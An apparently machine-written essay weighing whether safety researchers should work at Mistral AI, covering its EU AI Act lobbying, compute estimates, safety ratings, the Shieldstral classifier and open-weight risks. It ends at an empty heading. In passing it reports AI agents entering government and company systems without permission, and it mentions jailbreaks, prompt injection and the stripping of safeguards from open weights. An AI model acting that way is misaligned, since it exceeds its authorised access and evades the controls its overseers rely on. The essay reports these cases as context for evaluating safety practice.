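# Should safety-minded researchers join Mistral AI?

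## Mistral AI and its lobbying over the EU AI Act

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large AI models, the kind used in chatbots and coding assistants. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, formerly of Google and Meta, founded it in Paris in April 2023. It has since become Europe's leading developer of such models. It publishes many of them with open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model on their own machines and modify it. The company cannot recall a model after releasing it this way.

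Mistral sells mainly to large firms and governments. Its website describes tailored systems for customers in finance, manufacturing, defence, energy and the public sector, including HSBC, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and the French Ministry of Defence. Its selling point is that a bank or ministry can adapt a model and host it on its own servers, without sending data to an American provider. The company raised €3 billion in September 2026 (Euronews, *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round*, 2026). Mistral's announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, reports a valuation of more than €21 billion, over 125 global enterprise customers and operations in 20 countries. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the science team has grown from three people to roughly 300.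 Mistral launched Large 4, its largest model so far, in October 2026. It has one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time.

A job offer from Mistral is a difficult one for someone who worries about catastrophic risk from AI. The company intends to spend much of its new money on more powerful models, and it came last of nine companies in an independent safety ranking in July 2026. A capable hire might help it build and release dangerous systems sooner, but might also be one of the few people there who know how to make those systems safer. The decision depends partly on how Mistral responds to proposed constraints. The best-documented example is its campaign over the EU's AI Act, which it began within weeks of opening for business.

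### The campaign of 2023

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act focused on how AI is used. It would have banned a few applications, put stricter rules on risky ones and left most of the rest alone. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, attention moved to foundation models, which developers can adapt to many uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that would have required every provider of a foundation model to show the authorities how it dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Makers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

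Mistral hired its first employee that same month and raised €105 million about a week later. Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022, advised the company. In office he had wanted stricter rules, and he told a conference in New York in 2022, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." The quotation comes from the fullest account of the episode, by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. In 2023 O was Mistral's main lobbyist, and he argued that the proposed rules on foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models from emerging.

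A little over two months after Mistral's founding, its representatives met Roberto Viola, who heads the Commission's digital department. O, the chairman of Airbus and a partner in a venture fund initiated an open letter warning that the Act would impose disproportionate costs and liability on developers of foundation models. About 150 European companies signed it. O and Mensch both joined the French prime minister's advisory committee on generative AI, alongside representatives of Google and Meta. Mistral's representatives also dined with President Macron at the Élysée, as did those of Dust, another French start-up. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce it the next.

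By October the negotiators in Brussels were discussing a tiered compromise, in which most foundation models would face light duties and a top class of "very capable" ones would face regular checks by outside auditors. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published during the talks, cites an estimate that about ten providers would fall into that class. In November Mensch responded with a public statement that lawmakers should regulate the uses of AI rather than the models. He supported binding product-safety law for applications, and compared a model to a programming language, which nobody regulates merely because criminals can use it to write malware. The same month France, Germany and Italy took a similar position. They wanted codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding rules, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over it.

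The two sides settled in December, after 36 hours of talks. The Act requires all developers of what it calls general-purpose AI models to meet documentation and transparency rules. Only developers of models classed as posing systemic risk must also assess and reduce severe risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. "In its final form, the AI Act is perfectly manageable for us," Mensch told *Le Monde*.

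O had money at stake. His Mistral shares have reportedly earned him €23 million, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, but this is probably the value of his stake on paper, since the shares do not trade publicly and the group mentions no sale. When O left office, France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government and from owning shares in technology companies. French senators criticised the conflict of interest, but the group does not report any ruling that O broke these conditions.

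### The Microsoft deal

In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and agreed to offer Mistral's models through its cloud service. The deal embarrassed those who had defended Mistral as the way to escape dependence on American technology. The French government denied that it had known of the deal. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to find out whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that many people involved in the negotiations had noticed the big American firms lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them.

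There is little evidence that Mistral acted as a front for Microsoft. Two companies with the same interest will lobby for the same thing without any arrangement between them, and Microsoft held its view before Mistral existed. Minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained show Microsoft urging the Commission in March 2023 to regulate the risk of applications "and not the technology"; OpenAI had made the same argument shortly before it released ChatGPT. In mid-October, Microsoft was still sending member states its own position paper, asking them to limit the rules to the most capable models. Microsoft's €15 million investment was also small compared with the €105 million that Mistral had raised in its first weeks.

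A weaker charge is better supported. Mistral had asked governments to spare it from rules for the sake of European independence. Within three months of getting a text it could accept, it took money from one of the firms that Europe was supposed to become independent of. Whether or not the deal was already being prepared during the negotiations, politicians who had used their influence on Mistral's behalf had reason to feel that they had not been told everything.

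### Uses or models?

There is a serious case for Mistral's position, though campaigners tend to treat it as plain self-interest. The same model can write a limerick or help diagnose a patient. Both the harm and the sensible precaution depend on the setting, which is why law has usually dealt with the finished product. A regulator that examines the bare model has to guess at thousands of possible uses. Compliance also has a fixed cost. Google can employ a department to draft risk assessments, whereas Mistral had 22 employees at the time of the December deal, and any who wrote documents for Brussels were not building models. If heavy duties had kept newcomers out, Europe would have ended up with careful rules for a market dominated by a few American companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, one of the critics, provides some evidence for this worry when it complains that a handful of firms are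 close to a monopoly in advanced AI.

The critics reply that regulating only uses puts the burden on the wrong people. A hospital or a small software firm that builds on someone else's model cannot inspect the training data and lacks both the skill and the computing power to search the model for dangerous abilities, while the developer can do both. Exempting developers would therefore shift costs onto thousands of European businesses that build on their models, most of them smaller than Mistral. A tiered law can spare the small challengers by setting the threshold high enough, and negotiators were already discussing tiers in October, a month before Mensch made his statement.

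Mistral's position is reasonable for a harm like a biased hiring tool, where a court can identify the employer who uses it. It is much weaker for the dangers that concern safety researchers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model to plan a cyberattack will not file a risk assessment, and hacking is already illegal. In such a case, the last chance to take precautions is before the developer publishes the weights, and rules on uses would leave that decision wholly to the company. Mistral's argument from its small size is also weaker now that it is worth €21 billion and can afford a compliance team.

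### What the lobbying changed

It is undisputed that Mistral got meetings, seats on a government committee and access to the president, while most start-ups of its size struggle to get even a reply. It is also undisputed that France adopted a position close to Mistral's, and that the final Act requires less of ordinary general-purpose models than Parliament's text of June 2023 did, with risk assessment required only for the largest ones.

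Corporate Europe Observatory goes further and holds that Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". That is plausible but hard to prove, because so many others were pushing for the same outcome. Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Industry and trade associations accounted for 185 of the 277 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament registered in the group's 2023 data, with Google and Microsoft near the top. The French government wanted a national champion for its own reasons, and might well have resisted the Parliament's text without O's prompting. Polu's remark about the president is the best single piece of evidence that the start-ups moved French policy, but it comes from the founder of a different company and concerns a speech rather than a clause of the Act.

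Mistral lost on the principle. Mensch wanted no rules on models as such, and the three governments wanted codes of conduct instead of law, but the Act regulates models and sets binding duties for the largest ones. The lighter rules for smaller developers, which Mistral had fought for, may also have been less useful to it than they seemed, because it may have outgrown them before the Act became law. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that only OpenAI's GPT-4 met the threshold for the stricter rules. But Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation goes into training AI models, puts Mistral Large, released in February 2024, at 1.1 × 10^25 operations and its successor, Large 2, at 2.1 × 10^25. Epoch labels both figures as low-precision, and Mistral Large is so near the threshold that it could lie on either side.

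### What the Act and the Code of Practice require

The provider of a systemic-risk model must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce the severe risks it finds, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the model against theft and attack. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold. The duties for all general-purpose models apply too, such as providing technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The Act exempts open-source models from part of the paperwork, unless they are systemic-risk models.

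The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A breach can cost up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, declined to say which companies had received them (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

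The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns the Act's broad duties into procedures. It is voluntary, and developers may comply with the Act in other ways, but following the Code is a recognised way to show compliance. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains, covers only those with systemic risk. It commits a developer to write a safety framework setting out how it will identify severe risks, test for them and decide whether a model is fit for release. The developer must then assess each model before putting it on the market and keep monitoring it afterwards. Every signatory must examine the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

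For a prospective employee, the most interesting part of that chapter is Commitment 8, on who inside a company answers for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a developer must assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The developer must also give the people who hold them appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The Commission published this guidance only at the end of October 2026, and said it concentrated on the four roles because they most needed clarification. Companies are presumably still working out what the commitment means in practice.

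Mistral signed all three chapters of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to the list of signatories the Commission released in August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI was the one company that signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Mistral's full signature is to its credit, and surprising given its 2023 lobbying campaign. But the Safety and Security chapter adds no obligations for a developer with no model above the systemic-risk threshold, so the value of Mistral's signature on it depends on whether Mistral has such a model.

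Mistral set out its current positions on regulation in its "European AI playbook", published in April 2026. Most of the document concerns visas, capital and public procurement. In the passage on digital rules, Mistral asks the EU to remove overlaps between the AI Act and six other digital laws, create a single platform for reporting incidents, and let developers of general-purpose models test their systems in regulatory sandboxes, under a regulator's supervision. It no longer argues over whether the law should cover models, and it says that simplification should not sacrifice the rules' underlying goals. Much of this is sensible and routine, and one proposal would even add a burden by requiring AI providers with revenues above €500 million to submit independently verified environmental assessments before they could win public contracts.

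Two of the requests deserve more suspicion. Mistral wants new rules to apply only once the accompanying standards and guidelines are available. Technical standards often run years late, and their drafting committees are full of industry representatives, who could postpone the law by working slowly if the EU agreed to this. The request still sounds fair to a company that has to comply. Mistral also wants the EU to "define systemic-risk thresholds", although the Act already contains one, so it could be seeking either a clearer threshold or a higher one.

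### Is Mistral Large 4 over the threshold?

The current threshold is 10^25 operations. There are two rough ways to estimate whether Mistral Large 4 exceeds it, but neither replaces an official figure from Mistral or the Commission.

One method starts from the data. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a word or a fragment of one:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

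With 49 billion active parameters, Mistral Large 4 passes 10^25 operations of training compute at about 34 trillion tokens. Mistral is unlikely to disclose the missing token count. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of a university project that grades developers on disclosure, gave the company zero for explaining how it acquires training data and quotes its policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens for its 2024 V3 model. Training Mistral Large 4 on that many tokens would have taken 4.4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold.

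The other method starts from the hardware. Mistral says it trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors, and Franzen reports that training took roughly two months. If each processor performed 10^15 useful operations a second, the cluster would have reached the threshold in about 30 days and done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 60. To stay under the threshold for the full two months, the processors would have had to average less than about half that speed, or roughly a fifth of their rated peak at the usual 16-bit precision. Large training runs generally average more than that, but models like this one, which activate only a fraction of their parameters at a time, are harder to run efficiently.

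The hardware estimate seems more trustworthy because it uses figures from the company and a reporter, while the other estimate relies on a guessed token count. Between the preview and the release of the weights in late October, Mistral also trained the model for three more weeks with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. This adds to the total, because the Act counts all training computation. Mistral Large 4 is therefore probably over the threshold, though it could be somewhat below it.

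If Mistral Large 4 is over the line, the grace period for older models does not cover it, and the full set of systemic-risk duties has applied since its launch. The Act lets a developer argue that a model above the line poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics, but that would be hard to argue for a model that Mistral advertises as among the most capable open models in the world.

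## What Mistral does, and does not do, about safety

At an AI company, "safety" covers two kinds of work. Product safety deals with everyday misuse and failure, such as a chatbot that writes abuse, a user who talks a model out of its rules (a jailbreak), or an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a web page. Catastrophic-risk work deals with severe dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or run a major cyberattack, or one that its developers can no longer control. The two overlap, because the same filter can block an insult and a recipe for nerve gas. But customers pay for product safety and seldom ask about catastrophes, so a company can work hard on product safety and do little about catastrophic risk. Mistral seems to be such a company, and even its product safety is uneven.

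### The AI Safety Index

The broadest outside assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all AI. The summer edition, published in July, compares nine companies on 37 indicators across six domains, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute's staff gathered the evidence, and seven outside experts graded it, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The experts graded the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades within each domain, and averaged the domain grades.

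Mistral came last, with 0.33 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, came first with 2.66, a C+. Mistral got an F in risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety and governance, and a D- in information sharing. DeepSeek (0.47) and xAI (0.65) also failed. Mistral's place below DeepSeek matters little, because the gap is less than half the step from a C to a C+ and a different panel might have swapped them. The gap between Mistral and Anthropic is far too large to be explained by the choice of panel.

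For a prospective employee, the evidence sheets behind the grades are more useful than the grades. The staff looked for published tests of Mistral Large 3, then the company's flagship, in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming against developers, and manipulation. They found none. They also found no outside testing before release and no reward scheme for people who report flaws.

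Some of these gaps are common. None of the nine companies had commissioned an independent review of its safety evaluations, and the entries for DeepSeek and Alibaba are as empty as Mistral's in all five areas. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published results on weapons, cyberattacks and automated research. Mistral might reply that Large 3 was too far behind the best models to be dangerous. That may be true, but the missing tests are meant to check such claims, and Mistral has more reason than most companies to run them before release because it cannot recall its models.

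### How Mistral's models score

The institute also collected results from four sets of safety benchmarks. Meta's model had no results, which leaves seven companies to compare with Mistral.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Mistral Large 3 | Seven other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Resistance to jailbreaks, bias and harmful requests | 0.67 | 0.80 to 0.98 |
| AIR-Bench | Share of improper requests refused | 0.40 | 0.77 to 0.94 |
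| TrustLLM | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics, robustness | 0.50 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Center for AI Safety dashboard | Misuse, dishonesty, overconfidence and harmful behaviour (lower is better) | 69.3 | 34.8 to 60.2 |

Mistral is last on all four, though one of the results is doubtful. HELM Safety averages five tests, and Mistral scored 0.14 on one of them, a multiple-choice test of social bias called BBQ. Guessing at random among its three answers would score about 0.33, so the model may often have answered in a format that the scoring program could not read. Google's model scored 0.00 on the same test, and its published average leaves the test out. Leaving it out for Mistral too raises Mistral's average to about 0.81, slightly above that of the Chinese company Z.ai on the same four tests.

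The results on AIR-Bench are harder to dismiss. It contains 5,694 requests in 314 risk categories, and a model should refuse them all. Mistral Large 3 refused 40% of them, and only 21% in the group that includes cybersecurity. The results on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard are more mixed. In a test of how well AI agents resist malicious instructions, where lower is better, Mistral scored 90.9 against Anthropic's 44.5, but xAI and DeepSeek did about as badly. Mistral and DeepSeek both got the worst possible score on a test of whether models refuse hazardous virology questions, and Google was half a point better. Mistral beat both Anthropic and OpenAI on one test, which counts gratuitous harm in text adventure games.

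Mistral's low refusal rates are reasonable for customers who add their own filters. Mistral sells to firms that want to set their own rules, and a bank, for example, will put its own filters around the model. These benchmarks test the model without added filters, so they probably understate how safe a well-run installation is. Anyone who downloads the weights can use the model without a filter. Refusals offer limited protection in that case, because the institute found no safeguard in Mistral's released weights that would stop a user from training them away. It matters more whether an open model has the dangerous ability at all, and Mistral had published no tests of that.

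In Mistral's favour, the institute lists no case of the company's products causing serious harm, whereas OpenAI and Google face lawsuits over users' deaths and xAI's image generator produced sexualised pictures of children. The only incident in Mistral's entry is a theft in May 2026, when hackers took 450 repositories of its source code and training data and threatened to leak them. Mistral confirmed a breach through a contaminated software kit and said its core systems and user data were unaffected.

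### How far to trust the grade

The panel relied mainly on public documents, which companies could supplement by answering a 35-question survey. Five did, but Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI did not. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. Mistral may, for example, test whether its models can help with bioweapons and not publish the results.

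Mistral has published no whistleblowing policy, for example, and the reviewers disagreed about how to judge that. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there. The reviewers had more evidence about Meta and Google DeepMind, and found that those companies' policies looked better than their conduct. Mistral's F for governance therefore means that outsiders have no evidence of accountability, which is a weaker finding than evidence of abuse.

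The publisher is not neutral. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A company that disagrees with the institute loses marks on both. But both indicators belong to information sharing, Mistral's best domain, so they cannot explain the five Fs.

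The evidence also predates Mistral Large 4 and the new safety classifier that Mistral released in August. But these caveats don't justify raising the F to a pass. Silence is itself a problem when a company releases models that strangers will run without supervision, and Mistral had an easy opportunity to correct the record.

### The missing safety framework

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Mistral and other developers promised to publish the kind of safety frameworks that the Code of Practice now requires for systemic-risk models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists Mistral among six companies that made the promise and did not keep it. The institute still found no framework in June 2026.

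Mistral could have complied with little effort. Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic did best with 34%, and the median was 18%. Cohere, a Canadian company that, like Mistral, sells mainly to businesses, scored 8%. Its framework excludes loss of control because, Cohere says, the research behind that worry is immature. Mistral could have published something equally sceptical. Critics could then have challenged its position, and employees could have held the company to what it had published.

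A safety framework is the natural place for a company to write down what would make it delay or cancel a release. Without one, an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous has no agreed standard to appeal to. But a framework does not guarantee good conduct. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model.

Mistral Large 4 is probably a systemic-risk model, so Mistral may have written a framework by now. If so, the Code would require Mistral to give the framework to the AI Office, but Mistral would not have to publish it in full. The institute's evidence stops in June, so an applicant should ask whether a framework exists and whether they can read it before signing.

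### The safety team

Mistral has a safety team. The best description of it is in *Lead AI Scientist Safety*, Mistral's March 2026 job advertisement for someone to run the team from Paris. The team is responsible for safeguards in the models and the systems around them. It trains models to stay safe when users attack them, and builds classifiers that detect misuse in business settings. It studies the risks of AI agents, which use tools such as a browser or a code editor on a user's behalf, and develops defences against prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. It also investigates incidents and works on automated red-teaming, in which software searches for ways to make a model misbehave.

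This is serious technical work, and some of it is relevant to preventing a catastrophe. A company that cannot stop a stranger from hijacking its agents will not keep control of more capable ones. The job also involves threat models for agents, which describe what could go wrong and how, and a good lead could broaden that work considerably.

However, the advertisement mentions no catastrophic risks, such as biological and chemical weapons, major cyberattacks, loss of control or models that deceive their developers. "Misuse" could include the first few, but the advertisement ties it to "enterprise use cases", where users are less likely to attempt such attacks. It also doesn't mention a safety framework or any say over releases. Candidates need at least eight years in AI research or engineering, while experience in AI safety is only desirable. Mistral does list alignment and interpretability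 among the fields where publications would help an applicant, so it is at least open to safety researchers.

Another Mistral AI advertisement, *AI Scientist, Safety*, undated and now closed, has a similar emphasis. The job involved attacking models to find weaknesses, testing them for bias, building moderation tools and reading user reports of inappropriate content. It also involved helping with the company's policies on responsible use, which is the closest either advertisement comes to governance.

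Job advertisements are a rough guide, since companies write them to attract applicants and leave things out. But this one was for the head of the team, and if Mistral had wanted that person to prepare for catastrophic risks, it would have had good reason to say so.

### Shieldstral

The main public product of Mistral's safety research is Shieldstral, a classifier that checks other models' inputs and outputs. Most such classifiers sort content into fixed categories of harm. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* explains that the same text can be fine in a cybersecurity tool and harmful on a mental-health platform, so Shieldstral lets the operator write the rule in plain language instead.

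Each check has three parts: an instruction that sets the context and how strict to be, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the text or image to judge. The model computes one raw number for "yes" and another for "no", and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

For example, if the number for "yes" is higher by 2, the score is about 0.88. A score above 0.5 normally counts as a violation, though an operator can change that threshold.

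The hard part was teaching a small model to follow rules it had never seen. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, trained it on about 54 million examples, most of them from public datasets. For 4.4 million of these, they had another language model rewrite harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a closely related one. They then asked Shieldstral whether the text broke each rule, so it could not get both answers right by flagging everything unpleasant and had to use the specific rule in each question.

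The method worked, as measured by F1 score, which combines the share of violations a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On a validation set of unfamiliar rules, training on public data alone gave 61.1%, and adding the rewritten pairs raised that to 84.4%. The finished model, Shieldstral, has 3 billion parameters and scored 84.9% on text, level with an OpenAI classifier nearly seven times its size. On images it scored 83.8%, and the next best model scored 77.6%. The OpenAI model did better on unfamiliar rules, scoring 94.1% to Shieldstral's 91.3%, but it costs more to run because it writes out its reasoning before each answer.

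Flexible rules are useful because crude filters block legitimate work. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* cites Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose filters sent 8 to 9% of tasks to a weaker model in one outside test. A medical physicist found the model unusable because his work often involves the word "nuclear". Mistral has also released Shieldstral's weights for free, and it runs on a single graphics card, so small companies can use it.

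Shieldstral has limited bearing on catastrophic risk. Its training categories include weapons of mass destruction and hacking, and an operator could write a question about growing pathogens. But a score for whether a text concerns a forbidden subject does not measure how much the text would help an attacker. Shieldstral is also a separate program that the operator chooses to install, so someone who downloads a Mistral model to do harm will leave it out.

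### Defence work

Mistral's military business is growing. The Future of Life Institute lists a partnership with Helsing, a European maker of strike drones, to develop models that help defence systems interpret their surroundings and speed up battlefield decisions. Mistral also works with the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg, and in May 2026 it announced a five-year partnership with Airbus that includes its defence operations. Defence accounts for 10 to 15% of Mistral's revenue.

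Mensch has said that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business", and that a defence ministry has far more legitimacy to make them than a supplier. He accepts responsibility for choosing customers, but has indicated that smaller Mistral models could be used in drones and autonomous weapons. Anthropic, by contrast, refused in February 2026 to give the Pentagon a contract allowing any lawful use, and insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

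Mensch has a point about legitimacy. Voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company, and many Europeans would rather their armies did not depend on American suppliers. But legitimacy does not make a model reliable, and the developer knows best how often its model fails. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because it judged that today's systems fail too often. A supplier can respect a ministry's right to decide and still refuse to sell a component for a use in which the component would be unsafe. Mensch seems to leave that judgement to the buyer, much as in 2023 he wanted lawmakers to regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

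Researchers will differ on whether they could work for a company with defence contracts. The index is little help in deciding, because its reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case, so Mistral's F was not a judgment on its defence contracts.

### Indifference, or a different theory of risk?

In late September 2026 Mensch told CNBC that the American debate over AI safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Constantin reports in *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026) that Mensch argued companies need systems to contain AI agents, because agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect". Mensch added that Mistral gives its customers systems to monitor their agents. Mistral has no plans to slow down. Mensch called the American lead "not extremely large" and expected Mistral's next generation of models to close much of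 the gap.

He had grounds for the charge of negligence. Earlier that month an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission, and in July Anthropic had described three cases in which its models got into organisations' real systems during a test. But the day before the interview, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standards. Mistral had published no standard that could lead it to cancel a release.

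The Future of Life Institute calls Mistral the most dismissive of the nine companies about the risks of advanced AI. This fairly describes its public statements, but Mistral is not indifferent to the risks. Mensch appears to think of AI as powerful industrial software, which is dangerous when someone runs it carelessly and manageable with good engineering and a competent operator. The safety team's work on agents and Shieldstral both fit this view. If that view is right, talk of slowing down mostly distracts from the dull work of building secure systems.

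The theory has two weak points. It depends on a responsible operator between the model and the world, and open weights remove that operator. It also depends on the model not working against its containment. A developer can test whether a model would do this, but scheming is one of the five areas where the institute found no published tests from Mistral. Large 3 also did poorly by the theory's own standard, since it was among the worst models at resisting attacks on agents.

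Mensch probably means what he says about containment. But Mistral expects to catch up with its American rivals, so it should also expect the kind of containment failures they have had. By June 2026, it had published nothing explaining how it would recognise a model it should not release.

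## Whether joining would speed up AI or spread dangerous capabilities

The argument against joining Mistral has three premises: most jobs there make its models stronger, stronger Mistral models raise the risk of a catastrophe, and a new hire adds something the next candidate would not. The argument fails if any of these is false. If they are only partly true, the harm may be too small to settle the decision.

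*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, presents the argument that companies are racing to build powerful, general AI before anyone knows how to make it safe, so work that speeds them up leaves less time to find out. The guide calls this argument "very powerful", but it also counts a few jobs at these companies among the best for reducing the danger. Its 2024 update named Mistral as a contender to join the leading group.

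### Which jobs make the models stronger

80,000 Hours believes the great majority of jobs at such companies speed up AI. Researchers and engineers do this directly, while sales and fundraising staff bring in money, much of which Mistral intends to spend on more powerful models.

Much of Mistral's business is adapting finished models for banks, manufacturers and ministries, and this work can also speed up AI. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning and building applications were less likely to speed up the field than training larger models. That distinction has become less useful, because the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training. For example, three weeks of extra reinforcement learning raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from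 28% to 41%. Mistral also trained Large 4 in the same software environment that it offers to customers, so an engineer who improves that environment for an insurer improves it for Mistral's next flagship model too.

Safety jobs are the main exception, but even they may speed up AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, is widely considered a safety technique, but it also made chatbots far more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. Defences against prompt injection could do the same for Mistral, because customers will buy more agents if strangers can't hijack them. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much research of this kind reduces risk on balance. That seems right for Mistral's safety team, but nearly everyone else who joins would speed up AI or spread dangerous capabilities.

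### How close Mistral is to the frontier

A stronger Mistral model could raise risk by making the world's most capable AI arrive sooner, or by giving more people access to capabilities that already exist. The evidence for the first risk is weak, because Mistral is well behind the leading developers.

Mistral published comparisons by Surge, a company whose graders judged pairs of coding answers without knowing which model wrote them. The graders preferred Mistral's Large 4 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 only 22% of the time, but preferred it to three leading Chinese open models 56% to 64% of the time. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Mistral trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster, which Pierre Stock, its vice-president of science, called "a fraction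 of what all the competitors use".

Outside rankings are less favorable. Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the Large 4 preview 38 on its general index, behind open models from four Chinese developers. Artificial Analysis has since revised the index and Mistral has improved the model, but Maier (2026) still called it "mid-pack" in November in *Le Chonk on the Scales*.

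A company in Mistral's position has little direct effect on when the most capable systems arrive. It could speed them up indirectly, because a serious European rival gives the leading companies another reason to hurry, and other developers can learn from models they can download. But Mistral also competes with the leading companies for researchers, chips and investment, which could slow them down. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and both are probably small.

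80,000 Hours also gives two reasons why moving faster might reduce risk. If developers hold back now while the world's supply of computing power keeps growing, later progress could be more sudden and leave less time to adapt. An unusually responsible company might also do good by staying ahead of careless ones. The second reason hardly applies to Mistral, which came last in a safety ranking. The first could apply, but if Mistral is too far behind to do much harm by speeding up, speeding up wouldn't do much good either.

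For now, the case against joining depends mostly on what Mistral gives away. That could change quickly, because Mensch expects the next generation of models to close much of the gap and has no plans to slow down.

### What open weights spread

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* collects 11 experts' views on whether people worried about AI should take jobs that advance it. One thinks work at a small lab is probably fine, provided the lab is not pushing the state of the art and does not release models in ways that get around larger labs' precautions. Mistral meets the first condition, but its critics would say it fails the second. Another adviser more bluntly equates "closed" with "cooperating" and "open" with "defecting."

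The worry behind that remark is that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor use, ban abusers, repair weaknesses and withdraw the model. It can do none of this with copies that other people run. Those copies keep their trained refusals, but *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports that anyone who has the weights can often reverse them easily. Safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of recent open models.

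Closed models are not secure either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in models from xAI and Google. But those companies can patch their models for every user at once.

AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. In simulated attacks on a company network, it matched a closed model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. During that lag, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes later US government results in which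 Chinese models were also improving but still consistently behind.

On this account, an open release does most harm when it offers attackers something they cannot already download. Bengio and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean the danger a release adds to that from existing models and other technologies. AISI's tests predate Large 4 and included no Mistral model, so Large 4's marginal risk has to be estimated from other results.

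### The release of Mistral Large 4

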